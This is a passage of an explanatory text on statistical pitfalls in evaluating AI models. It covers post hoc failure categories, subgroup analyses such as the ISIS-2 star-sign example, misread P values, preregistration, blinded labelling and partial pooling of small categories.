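Applying the label to all 60 prompts fixes that problem but leaves another. Suppose ten prompts turn out to be urgent, and the model failed on 5 of them and 7 of the other 50. These counts match those for medication doses, so Fisher's test again gives P = 0.021. But the evaluator chose urgency because the failures shared it, so it is circular to use the same failures as evidence that urgency matters.

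Any set of failures will share something. Suppose that the prompts have 20 incidental features, such as a spelling mistake or a mention of a weekday. Each feature occurs in ten of the 60 prompts, and none of them affects the model. If the features are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them covers five or more of the 12 failures is

1 − (1 − 0.0206)²⁰ = 34%

With 100 features, the chance is 88%. A person reading the prompts could notice far more than 100 features, and cannot list the ones that would have seemed meaningful if other prompts had failed.

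When categories are made from failures, readers can also mistake a share of failures for a failure rate. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models as assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts, then used a language model to sort the 1,049 failures into eight categories. Fabricated or over-specified action items, such as a task nobody in the meeting had agreed to do, made up 15.8% of failures for GPT-5.2-chat and 9.9% for the weaker GPT-4.1-mini.

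The stronger model, GPT-5.2-chat, fabricated action items less often than GPT-4.1-mini, although Khairy and colleagues call this the stronger model's distinctive failure. GPT-5.2-chat had 177 failures and GPT-4.1-mini had 523, in roughly equal numbers of questions, so the percentages correspond to about 28 fabricated action items for the stronger model and 52 for the weaker one. These errors make up a larger share of the stronger model's failures only because, compared with the weaker model, it made even fewer errors of most other kinds. The shares also don't show how often either model fails when someone asks about action items, because they leave out the questions about action items that each model answered correctly.

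### The aspirin trial and the star signs

The best-known demonstration of what a search through subgroups can produce comes from a medical trial, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2). The trial randomly assigned patients with suspected heart attacks to take either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Peto (2011) reports in *Current misconception 3* that 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin died of vascular causes (9.4%), compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 given a placebo (11.8%). The P value for the difference was below 0.000001.

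The investigators then divided the patients by astrological birth sign and looked through the 12 results for the least promising. Aspirin seemed to halve deaths among people born under Capricorn but to do nothing for those born under Libra or Gemini, two signs the investigators pooled after seeing the results.

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
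| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

The original report, *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988), gives the same results as odds. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for patients born under Libra or Gemini and to lower them by 28% for everyone else. Comparing those two effects gives a P value below 0.01. But there are 2,047 ways to split 12 signs into two groups, and the most striking split will usually look significant even if aspirin works equally well for everyone.

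The investigators meant the analysis as a warning. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of *The Lancet* wanted a table of subgroup results, and the investigators agreed on the condition that the table's first line compare birth signs.

An earlier heart-attack trial, ISIS-1, shows how unstable such findings are. According to a table from CTSU, the Clinical Trial Service Unit at Oxford, the drug atenolol reduced deaths in the first two days by 71% among people born under Leo, the only sign with a significant benefit on its own. When the investigators counted deaths over the first week instead, only Scorpio showed a significant benefit.

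ISIS-2 compared treatment effects, whereas a test of prompt categories compares failure rates. Within each birth sign, some patients in the trial received aspirin and others a placebo, and the subgroup analysis compared aspirin's effect across signs. Comparing failure rates across prompt categories is more like asking whether people born under Gemini die more often than others. The closest match to the trial in AI testing is to compare one model's difference in failure rates between categories with another model's.

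The ISIS-2 investigators argued that a drug which works overall probably works in the same direction in most kinds of patient, so the overall result is a better guide to the effect in a subgroup than that subgroup's own data. This argument doesn't carry over to failure rates, because there is no similar reason to expect a model to fail equally often on questions about doses and questions about nutrition. Choosing a grouping after seeing its results is still a danger, as it is with any quantity.

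### Plausible labels and moving boundaries

A medically sensible label can be just as misleading as a star sign, though few people would believe a finding about star signs. In ISIS-2, aspirin also appeared not to reduce deaths among patients with diabetes or among those with an earlier heart attack. These differences were about as large as the astrological one. The investigators doubted both findings. Among patients with an earlier heart attack, for example, aspirin significantly reduced the number of new heart attacks, from 66 to 38 in groups of similar size.

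A plausible explanation adds little support if the researcher thought of it after seeing the result. Sleight (2000), in *Debate*, observes that researchers can usually find an explanation for a chance effect. Bath, Howard and Hacke (2025) give an example in *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*. One trial suggested that surgery to clear the neck arteries might help men more than women. Women have smaller arteries, which could make the operation riskier. But if women had done better, researchers could have pointed out that men have more advanced arterial disease. Bath and colleagues therefore recommend stating the expected direction in advance. An evaluator who expects the model to do worse on prompts about doses should write that down before the test.

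Researchers can also move a category's boundary in ways that seem minor. Bath and colleagues describe a trial of the stroke drug piracetam that was designed to compare patients treated within six hours with those treated later. The drug showed no benefit within six hours. When the researchers moved the boundary to seven hours, the drug showed a possible benefit (P = 0.07), and a second trial enrolled only patients treated within seven hours. The organisers stopped that trial early because it was unlikely to succeed, and never published its results.

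Researchers testing another stroke drug, clomethiazole, had planned to compare patients by their score on a severity scale. The drug appeared to help the most severe cases. The researchers then redefined severity as having a particular stroke syndrome and used that definition to choose patients for a second trial. That trial had 1,198 patients and found no significant benefit.

These two failures don't prove that changing the definition caused the original findings. Bath and colleagues describe three more pairs of trials in which researchers defined the subgroup in advance, and none of those follow-up trials confirmed the benefit either. One of the original trials tested 15 subgroups. Defining the categories in advance removes one source of false findings but does not solve the problem of multiple comparisons.

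### A type of failure that depended on the classifier

When a response can fail in several ways, the type of failure that appears most common may depend on the rule for assigning labels. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) aimed to measure *compositional collapse*, in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models answered mathematical word problems in 11 languages. The same grader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, checked each response for evidence of each type of failure. Collapse came out as the most common type in every model.

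But 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence of more than one type. Nearly all of these combined collapse with *reasoning drift*, in which correct early steps lead to a later error that spreads. The classifier tested for the types in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and labeled each failure with the first type that matched. When Beesetty tested for drift first, drift became the most common type in 11 of the 12 models. Across all six orders that could affect the result, collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures.

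Beesetty then asked native speakers of all 11 languages to judge 179 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. To measure agreement, the study used *Cohen's kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the native speakers and the grader was 0.932 for whether the answer was correct. They agreed on whether a failure was a collapse in 50.7% of 142 responses. Chance alone would give 45.7%, so kappa was (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

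Such low agreement might mean that nobody can apply the category consistently. To test this, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language judge the same 142 responses.

| Who judged whether a failure was a collapse | Responses compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First native speakers and the grader | 142 | 0.093 |
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| Second native speakers and the grader with its original instructions | 106 | 0.147 |
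| Second native speakers and the same grader with the human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |

People agreed with one another fairly well, and the grader agreed with them almost as well once it had the same instructions. The problem was therefore mostly the original instructions, not the category or the model used as grader. Those instructions defined collapse more broadly and told the grader to look for every type of failure in each response, which may have made it more likely to find some.

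The study also found a faulty test item. One problem depends on Ibrahim's puppies having spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave the spots out. The reference answer is 89%, while the translated text supports 11%. All 12 models scored zero on this problem in both languages. Bengali appeared nowhere else in the test, so a table of results by language would have shown a 100% failure rate for Bengali because of a missing phrase.

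The study's 2,316 graded responses cover a narrow range of problems. They come from 22 problems, which are versions of only eight underlying structures with different numbers. The structure with the spotted puppies supplied 57 of the 142 responses in the human comparison. Over all 142, the grader found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first native speakers did, but without that structure the ratio was 1.17. The study is good evidence that the order of tests and the wording of instructions can create an apparent pattern, but it can't show how often this happens with other types of problem or other sets of categories.

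### Fixing the labels before the results

Unlike labels for types of failure, topic labels depend only on the prompt, so an evaluator can assign them before the model answers anything. Doing this prevents most post hoc relabelling.

An evaluator first needs to write a rule for each category. "Medication doses" might include any question whose answer depends on how much of a drug to take or how often. The rules also need to cover prompts that fit two categories, such as "How much ibuprofen can I take with my blood pressure tablets?" The evaluator can give one category priority, or count the prompt in both and allow for the overlap in the analysis. Rules can't anticipate every case, and an evaluator who already knows where similar models fail can write the rules to fit those failures.

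If the model has already answered the prompts, people who haven't seen its responses or scores should do the labelling, using only the prompts and the rules. ISIS-2 used this kind of *blinding* for its heart tracings. Three observers classified each tracing without knowing which treatment the patient had received, and the trial coordinator decided when no two of them agreed.

Blinding can also protect the scoring of responses. In Khairy and colleagues' study of meeting assistants, the automated grader was given only the transcript, the question and the answer, not why the search had chosen that question. Blinding is harder when the categories are topics, because a grader can tell from reading a question that it is about ibuprofen.

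Blinding prevents labellers from favouring a result, but not from making mistakes. Random mistakes usually make a real gap look smaller. Suppose labellers in the invented example mistakenly swap two of the ten dose prompts with two of the other 50, all chosen at random. The expected failure rate on doses falls from 50% to 43%, the rate for the rest rises from 14% to 15%, and the gap shrinks from 36 to about 27 points. Blinding is also never quite complete, because an experienced labeller may guess which prompts are hard for models.

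Two people should label the prompts independently to show whether the rules are clear. Kappa summarises their agreement, but the evaluator should also list the disagreements in each category, because one badly defined label can go unnoticed in an overall figure. If the labellers disagree only about the questions on ibuprofen with food and paracetamol with alcohol, the evaluator can report both results: 5 of 10 against 7 of 50, and 5 of 8 against 7 of 52 when those two questions move to the other group. Agreement does not prove that the labels are right. Beesetty points out that both groups of native speakers read the same illustrative example, so they may have agreed because they shared a narrow reading of the category.

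The evaluator then saves the labels in a dated file and deposits a copy where nobody can alter it. The evaluator can instead publish a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Either method shows that the labels have not changed since that date, but the evaluator could still have seen the results earlier.

Some later changes are justified, as the missing spots in the Bengali problem show. A change log should record each change, its date and reason, who made it, and whether that person knew the results. The main analysis should still use the frozen labels, with the revised analysis beside it. The evaluator should also check passing prompts for faults as carefully as failing ones. Otherwise, they will find reasons to remove failures but miss responses that passed only because the reference answer was wrong.

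### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means publicly recording the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), Vaccaro argues that researchers should preregister behavioural experiments on AI agents, and proposes a template. Researchers would specify the exact model version and settings, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding responses. They would also state which analyses are exploratory and confirm that data collection has not begun. A plan for a category test would add the category rules, the frozen label file and the planned comparisons.

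Vaccaro lists choices that can distort such experiments, including deciding after the fact which items to include and adjusting a coding scheme after seeing which interpretation supports the hypothesis. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, which is called *anchoring*. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some combinations showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have reported any of these conclusions by choosing a suitable combination.

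One objection to preregistration is that it makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this makes it more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions and report one. The same ease lets an evaluator run the test privately, find the weak category, and then register a plan to look for it, which is the main weakness of preregistration. The template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompt versions and models they tried, but a dishonest researcher can leave these out. Vaccaro concedes this but argues that a public record makes deception riskier.

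Preregistration doesn't make every planned result reliable. Peto considers a single planned subgroup analysis with a predicted direction somewhat more trustworthy than other subgroup analyses, but warns that analyzing several planned subgroups can still give seriously wrong answers.

### Reading failures to find new weaknesses

These safeguards should not stop an evaluator from reading the failures and looking for patterns, because categories fixed in advance can reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to include. Nobody would plan a category for problems whose translations omit a phrase, for example. Beesetty found that fault by investigating an odd pattern of disagreement between people and the grader.

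A search that uses earlier results can also find more failures than a fixed plan. Khairy and colleagues compared several ways of choosing up to 200 questions about a meeting. When their program used earlier results to choose the next kind of question, 7.1% of its questions produced failures, compared with 2.9% when it chose the kinds at random. The 7.1% does not estimate how often users would see a failure, because the program was searching for failures. The extra failures are still real, and all five models that the researchers tested failed on 124 of the 1,047 questions in the final collection.

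An accurate report of a pattern found this way would state that five of the 12 failures came from users in a hurry, that the evaluator noticed this while reading the failures, and that the category was not part of the plan. It would also give the number of prompts of that kind that the model passed, and describe the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new prompts. Writing that "the model is weak on urgent requests" would overstate the evidence.

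ISIS-2 tested a hypothesis that came from earlier data. The trial studied streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, as well as aspirin. Animal experiments suggested that such drugs would work only within a few hours of a heart attack, but a review of earlier trials had found signs of benefit in patients treated later. The investigators therefore accepted patients up to 24 hours after their pain began, and planned in advance to analyse the results by length of delay. Streptokinase reduced deaths among those treated more than six hours after the pain began (P = 0.02).

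## Why a small P value does not prove that a weak category has been found

Suppose the evaluator of the health assistant had avoided all of these problems. The test plan named a single comparison, medication doses against the rest, and nobody relabelled a prompt afterwards. Fisher's test still gives P = 0.021, with no other comparisons to correct for. This P value is not the probability that the finding is false, although many readers would conclude that the finding has a 2% chance of being false.

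### From a P value to the chance that a finding is false

The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if topic makes no difference. The evaluator wants to know the probability that topic makes no difference, given the result. These probabilities can differ greatly, just as most people with measles have a fever but few people with a fever have measles.

To calculate the reverse probability, we also need to know how often the result would occur if topic did matter, and how plausible a difference was before the test. Suppose that if topic matters, the true failure rates are 32.5% on doses and 17.5% on other topics, a gap of 15 points. A model with these rates would fail 12 of the 60 prompts on average. The table shows how many of 12 failures would be on dose prompts with and without this gap.

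| Failures among the 10 dose prompts (invented data) | Observed gap in points | Probability with no true gap | Probability with a true gap of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 0 or less | 68% | 28% |
| 3 | 12 | 21% | 29% |
| 4 | 24 | 8.1% | 25% |
| 5 (observed) | 36 | 1.8% | 12.7% |
| 6 | 48 | 0.24% | 3.8% |
| 7 or more | 60 or more | 0.02% | 0.7% |

Five dose failures would be unusual either way, but they are about seven times as probable with the gap as without it. Bayes' rule turns this ratio into odds:

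odds of a true gap after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the result with the gap / probability without it)

If one category in ten has such a gap, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the ratio of 7.1 gives 0.79 to 1, so the chance that topic makes no difference is still 56%. If half of all categories have such a gap, that chance is 12%. Even if the true gap were as wide as the observed 36 points, the ratio would be only about 16, and with one category in ten having such a gap, the chance of no difference would be 36%. The P value is 0.021 in all three cases. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't change what a P value means, so an adjusted P value of 0.12 is not a 12% chance that the finding is false.

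Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, made similar calculations for a single unbiased experiment. A result of exactly P = 0.05 gives odds of only about 3 to 1 in favour of a real effect. For that result to have a false positive risk of 5%, a researcher would have to be 87% sure before the experiment that the effect was real. If the prior chance of a real effect is one in ten, even P = 0.001 in a well-powered experiment leaves a false positive risk of 8%.

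Greenland and colleagues list a related misreading, that a small P value makes a similar result likely if the test is repeated. Suppose the health assistant's true gap were 36 points and a new set of 60 prompts again produced 12 failures. The observed gap would then be significant 67% of the time, compared with 17% if the true gap were 15 points.

People trained in statistics often make these mistakes too. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covers 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one, 80% of methodology instructors accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant result. In another, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether such a result proves a hypothesis or gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

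### Counting true and false findings

Suppose evaluators examine 100 categories across many tests, and ten of the categories truly differ from the rest. The tests have a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 30%. *Power* is the probability of a significant result when a true difference of a stated size exists.

- Of the 10 categories that differ, 30% give a significant result, which makes 3 true findings.
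- Of the 90 that do not differ, 5% give a significant result, which makes 4.5 false findings on average.
- Of the 7.5 significant results, 4.5 are false, or 60%.

*Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* makes the same calculation for laboratory experiments, and describes power of 30% as common in published neuroscience. In general, if a share π of the categories truly differ and α is the false-positive rate,

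false share of significant results = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

| Categories that truly differ, of 100 | False share with 30% power | False share with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 36% |
| 40 | 20% | 9% |
| 55 | 12% | 5% |

Fisher's test has a false-positive rate of only 2.1% in the invented example, but its power is also low. Suppose evaluators tested 100 models this way, with 12 failures in each test, and checked medication doses each time. If ten of the models had a true gap of 15 points and the others had none, the evaluators would get 1.7 true findings and 1.9 false ones on average, so about half the significant results would still be false.

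*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* argues that the chance a finding is true depends on its prior probability, the study's power and the significance level. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, concludes that anyone who treats P = 0.05 as a discovery will be wrong at least 30% of the time. A reply, *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, objects that Colquhoun's example assumes scientists' hypotheses are right only about 10% of the time. If they are right 55% of the time and power is 80%, only 5% of significant results are false, as in the last row of the table.

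Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, reject the whole approach, arguing that these shares are irrelevant to judging a statistical test and distract from the evidence. Choosing the pool of categories is certainly difficult. Medication doses could belong to a pool of all topics anyone has tested, of medical topics, or of topics that involve arithmetic, and each pool may have a different share of true differences. Nobody has measured that share for AI tests.

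The count is still useful to a developer who investigates every category with P < 0.05, because that developer does have a pool of findings, and each false one costs money. But "truly differ" has to mean differ by enough to matter. A model's true failure rates on two topics are probably never exactly equal, so if any difference counted, nearly all 100 categories would differ and almost no finding would be false. The developer would then need to worry about the size of the gap.

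### Why significant gaps are usually too wide

With 12 failures in all, a category of ten prompts is significantly worse than the rest only if it has at least five of the failures, which puts its failure rate at least 36 percentage points higher. If the true gap is 15 points, every such result overstates it by a factor of at least 2.4. The average significant gap is about 40 points, or 2.6 times the true one.

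This exaggeration happens even if the test is unbiased. Over all possible results, the observed gaps average about 15 points, but an evaluator who reports only significant gaps discards every result close to the true gap. Picking the worst of six categories adds to the exaggeration. Estimating all the categories together reduces it by pulling the dose estimate towards the overall rate.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the *exaggeration ratio* as the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect. They also calculate the chance that a significant result points in the wrong direction, a *Type S* (sign) error. When estimates follow a bell curve, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a problem below 50% power. Sign errors become a problem below 10% power. In the invented example, the test cannot produce a significant result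 that wrongly favors the model on doses, because even if it had no failures on doses, the difference from the rest would not be significant.

Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (P = 0.015). Other research has found that influences on the sex ratio usually shift it by about one percentage point. If that were the true difference, a significant result from a study of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin argue that a significant result from a small study should make readers suspect an overestimate, although many people find such a result especially impressive.

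Their method needs an assumed true effect, which they insist must come from outside the data. Using the observed 36 points would hide the problem, because the test has reasonable power to detect a gap that wide. An evaluator could use gaps found in earlier tests of similar models, and should try several values. The ratio is an average, so dividing 36 by 2.6 does not give a corrected estimate for this test.

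Some defenders of significance testing think there are better ways to express these concerns. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (Type M is Gelman and Carlin's name for errors of magnitude) recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the gap starts at 7 points, so if the comparison was planned, the evaluator can claim a gap of more than 5 points but not one of more than 10. The paper also recommends reporting the *critical effect size*, the smallest effect that could have been significant. Here it is 36 points, which the evaluator can report without guessing the true gap.

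Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, goes further and calls sign errors conceptually incoherent, because in a directional test they are ordinary false positives. In a reply on the same page, Gelman recommends using both measures regularly and doing a design calculation before nearly every study. Both sides agree that selecting significant results inflates estimates. For a small category, the critical effect size is easier to report as a warning, and the exaggeration ratio shows roughly how serious the inflation would be if the true gap were modest.

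### A large P value does not show that a category is safe

Suppose the model had passed all ten pregnancy prompts and failed 12 of the other 50. Fisher's test gives P = 0.19, so the category does not differ significantly from the rest. The Wilson interval for the failure rate on pregnancy prompts reaches 28%. The Newcombe interval for the difference in failure rates (pregnancy minus the rest) runs from −37 to 5 percentage points, so the model might be slightly worse on pregnancy than elsewhere. A model that fails on 20% of pregnancy questions would pass all ten prompts 11% of the time.

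The original results for nutrition are no more reassuring. The model failed one of ten prompts, and comparing nutrition with the other prompts gives P = 0.67, but the interval for the failure rate runs from 2% to 40%. Someone who takes the large P value to mean there is no problem could release a model that gives bad advice on two nutrition questions in five.

Small tests miss most moderate weaknesses. With 12 total failures, a category of ten prompts with a true gap of 15 points gives a non-significant result 83% of the time. In the example of 100 categories, 7 of the 10 that truly differ are among the 92.5 non-significant results. A non-significant result therefore lowers the chance that a category differs from 10% to only 7.6%.

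How an evaluator presents a result affects how people interpret it. The review describes research with Australian students in which 39% interpreted non-significant results as showing no effect when they saw significance test results, but only 13% did so when they saw confidence intervals.

To claim that a category is safe, an evaluator should state the highest acceptable failure rate and check that the whole interval lies below it. If the limit is 5%, the model would have to pass about 73 prompts without a failure to bring the upper end of the Wilson interval down to 5%. The claim would then cover only prompts similar to those tested.

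### What a P value can do

The American Statistical Association's first statement on a specific matter of statistical practice was *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). The first of its six principles is that a P value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. The statement also warns that a P value does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true or measure the size of an effect, and that nobody should base a decision only on whether it passes a threshold. It adds that researchers should disclose every analysis they ran.

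Wasserstein and Lazar report that the experts who drafted the statement debated at length how to describe a P value close to 0.05. The final text says that such a value is by itself only weak evidence against the null hypothesis, and that a fairly large P value is not evidence for the null hypothesis.

A 2019 editorial in one of the American Statistical Association's (ASA) journals recommended abandoning the term "statistically significant". The ASA's president then set up a task force, partly to prevent readers from mistaking the editorial for official policy. The resulting *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends P values and significance tests as important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. It accepts thresholds when someone has to make a decision, but says the thresholds should reflect the study's goals and the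 consequences of a wrong decision.

A P value can be low enough to justify following up a suspected weakness without proving that the weakness exists. If following up means writing 20 more prompts, a developer might do so for every category with P < 0.20. Retraining the model costs far more, so it should require stronger evidence than one small P value.

P values can also help an evaluator decide which categories to investigate first when the categories differ in size. Suppose the model fails on 2 of 3 prompts about vaccines, 12 of 30 about doses, and 10 of 100 on other topics. Vaccines have the highest failure rate (67%), but comparing each category with the 100 prompts on other topics gives P = 0.035 for vaccines and P = 0.0004 for doses. The evaluator should investigate doses first, unless vaccine errors would do much more harm.

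A P value depends on both the size of the gap and the number of prompts. With 10,000 dose prompts, 50,000 others and an overall failure rate of 20%, a gap of one percentage point would give a P value of about 0.02. The 36-point gap in the invented test gave practically the same P value, but a one-point gap would matter far less to users. Reporting the gap and its interval beside the P value makes this difference obvious.

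A P value also does not account for errors in how the model was tested. Rubin emphasises that the false-positive rate of a significance test covers only random sampling error. The chance of wrongly concluding that a model is weak on doses may be much higher than that rate, because a judge that is too strict about doses can also produce a small P value.

### What would justify a stronger conclusion

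The formula for the false share shows two ways to make a significant result more trustworthy. The evaluator can plan a single comparison, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%. The evaluator can also test a category where there is good reason to expect a weakness, such as similar failures in earlier versions of the model, because a true difference is then more likely from the start. The evaluator has to record that reason before seeing the results. Krishnamachari gives computing researchers the same advice and asks for a hypothesis specific enough that the experiment could prove it wrong.

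Using more prompts increases power. If the invented test had ten times as many prompts in every category, it would have about a 90% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points. A gap of about 9 points would be enough for significance, and significant results would overstate the true gap by only about 6% on average. If half the categories tested this way truly differed, about 5% of the significant results would be false positives.

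Weak results that agree across several sets of prompts can also combine into strong evidence. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, five studies each find P = 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard formula for combining independent results gives an overall P value of 0.01. Even when an effect is real, if two studies each have 80% power to detect it, only one of them will be significant in 32% of cases. An evaluator should therefore compare the sizes of the gaps instead of counting significant results. Krishnamachari adds that researchers should choose the test conditions in advance and report them all, including those where the expected effect does not appear.

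Agreement across models is weaker evidence than it looks. When five models answer the same 60 prompts, any peculiarity of those prompts can affect all five. In Beesetty's study, for example, all 12 models failed the same translated problem because it was missing a phrase.

Even on separate sets of prompts, models may share a weakness because their developers trained them on similar data or started from the same base model. Their shared failures may be real, but they are not independent evidence of a general weakness in AI models. If five models were nearly identical and answered the same prompts, five P values of 0.10 would amount to one P value of 0.10, not 0.01. Agreement is more informative when the models come from different developers and different people wrote the prompts.

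## Estimating all categories together

The tests so far assess whether chance could explain the gap between medication doses and the rest. A developer deciding what to fix may care more about the model's true failure rate on dose questions. The observed rate of 50% is probably too high, since the evaluator noticed the category because of its failures. The other five categories help correct it because their failure rates are all 10% or 20%, which suggests that a true rate of 50% would be unusual for this model.

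*Partial pooling* uses this information by estimating all the categories together. It moves each estimate from the category's own rate towards the overall rate of 20%, and moves it furthest when the category has few prompts. The result lies between using each category's own rate and giving every category the overall rate.

### The calculation for the invented example

How far the estimates should move depends on how much the true failure rates differ between categories. The observed rates differ partly for that reason and partly by chance. The evaluator can separate the two in four steps:

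1. Calculate the variance of the six observed rates around their mean of 20%. This is (0.3² + 0 + 0 + 3 × 0.1²) / 5 = 0.024.
2. Calculate the variance that chance alone would produce if every category had a true rate of 20%. With ten prompts each, this is 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016.
3. Find the correlation ρ that explains the excess. The Beta-binomial model now describes the true rates of categories instead of prompts, so ρ is the correlation between two prompts in the same category. The expected variance is 0.016 × (1 + 9ρ). Setting this equal to 0.024 gives ρ ≈ 0.056.
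4. Convert ρ into a number of prompts, d = 1/ρ − 1 = 17.

The prior therefore counts as much as 17 extra prompts in each category, of which 20%, or 3.4, failed:

pooled failure rate = (3.4 + failures) / (17 + prompts)

| Category (invented data) | Observed rate | Pooled rate | 95% interval for the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication doses | 50% | 31% | 15% to 49% |
| Drug interactions, emergency symptoms | 20% | 20% | 7% to 37% |
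| Pregnancy, mental health, nutrition | 10% | 16% | 5% to 32% |

The gap between the failure rate on dose prompts and the average for the other categories shrinks from 36 to 13 percentage points. The probability that the dose failure rate is above 20% is about 90%. If the evaluator had tested 100 dose prompts and the model had failed 50, the same prior would have moved the estimate only from 50% to 46%.

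Statisticians call this method *empirical Bayes* because the prior is estimated from the same data as the failure rates. The intervals in the table are too narrow because they were calculated as if the prior were known, when it was estimated from only six categories.

### Adding prompts and repeated runs to the model

A *logistic mixed model* can also allow for differences between prompts in the same category. It works with the log-odds of failure, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, unlike a probability. For prompt i in category j,

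log-odds of failure = μ + aⱼ + bᵢⱼ

Here μ sets the overall level, aⱼ is the effect of the category and bᵢⱼ is the effect of the individual prompt. The model treats the category effects as draws from one bell curve and the prompt effects as draws from another, and estimates the width of each curve from the data. Effects that share a distribution are called *random effects*, and the model pools them, which means it pulls their estimates towards one another. It does not pool *fixed effects*, which have no shared distribution.

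Repeated runs let the mixed model separate differences between prompts from randomness in the responses. If each prompt has only one run, a category with 5 failures in 10 could contain five prompts that always fail or ten that fail half the time. Five runs of each prompt would usually show which. The model also accounts for the correlation between runs of the same prompt, but extra runs still do little to make the estimate of a category's effect more precise.

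NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent from run to run on the table task than on Formal Fallacies, but their performance varied more between questions. New questions would therefore do more to improve the estimate for the table task, while extra runs would help more with Formal Fallacies.

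Many planned runs may be unnecessary even for a whole test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops collecting responses once a pooled estimate is precise or stable enough. Pilditch tried it on three pass-or-fail tests of about 200 questions with ten runs each. It would have skipped 59% to 84% of the planned responses and changed the overall score by 0.6 percentage points on average.

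### Evidence from AI evaluations

The most direct test of pooling for small categories is an earlier one. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimated the accuracy of four small open models on subgroups of benchmark questions. They drew small samples from large benchmarks 1,000 times and compared each estimate with the accuracy on the full data, which served as the true value. Their estimator was

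pooled accuracy = w × subgroup's own accuracy + (1 − w) × predicted accuracy

w = A / (A + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance due to chance in the subgroup's own result, and A measures how much true accuracies differ from the predictions. The prediction came from a regression that used features such as the question text and the model's stated confidence. The invented example is a simpler version in which every category's prediction is the overall rate and w is 10/27.

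Across the multiple-choice benchmarks, pooling reduced the average squared error by 30% compared with using each subgroup's own accuracy. When every subgroup had exactly ten questions, the median reduction was 19%, about what an evaluator would gain by writing two more questions per category. With 50 questions, the reduction was 14%. The regression alone had less error than the subgroups' own results at ten questions but 52% more at 50, because its bias remained as chance error shrank.

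These benchmarks had between 40 and more than 200 subgroups, which give far more information about how subgroups differ than six categories do. The formula also needs care with tiny categories, because Fogliato and colleagues suggest estimating σ² from a subgroup's own accuracy, which gives zero if the model passes every prompt. For a category with no failures in ten prompts, the formula would then leave the estimated failure rate at 0%, while the Beta-binomial prior from the invented example would move it to 13%.

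Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian mixed models to evaluation results. They recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, because pooling can stabilise estimates where standard methods fail. Their worked examples are much larger. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The pooled accuracies were 47% and 84%, close to the simple averages, as expected with so much data.

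Another example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten runs per task and 11,650 results in total. Most tasks were either solved on every run or failed on every run. A Beta-binomial model predicted these results better than an ordinary binomial one, but the binomial model's prior allowed only modest differences between tasks, which may partly explain its poor fit. The institute's researchers do not always use the Beta-binomial model. Pilditch chose one based on log-odds instead because it was computationally more reliable. The true rates are unknown in both of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, so the examples show that the framework can handle complicated data, but not how accurate it is for a category of ten prompts.

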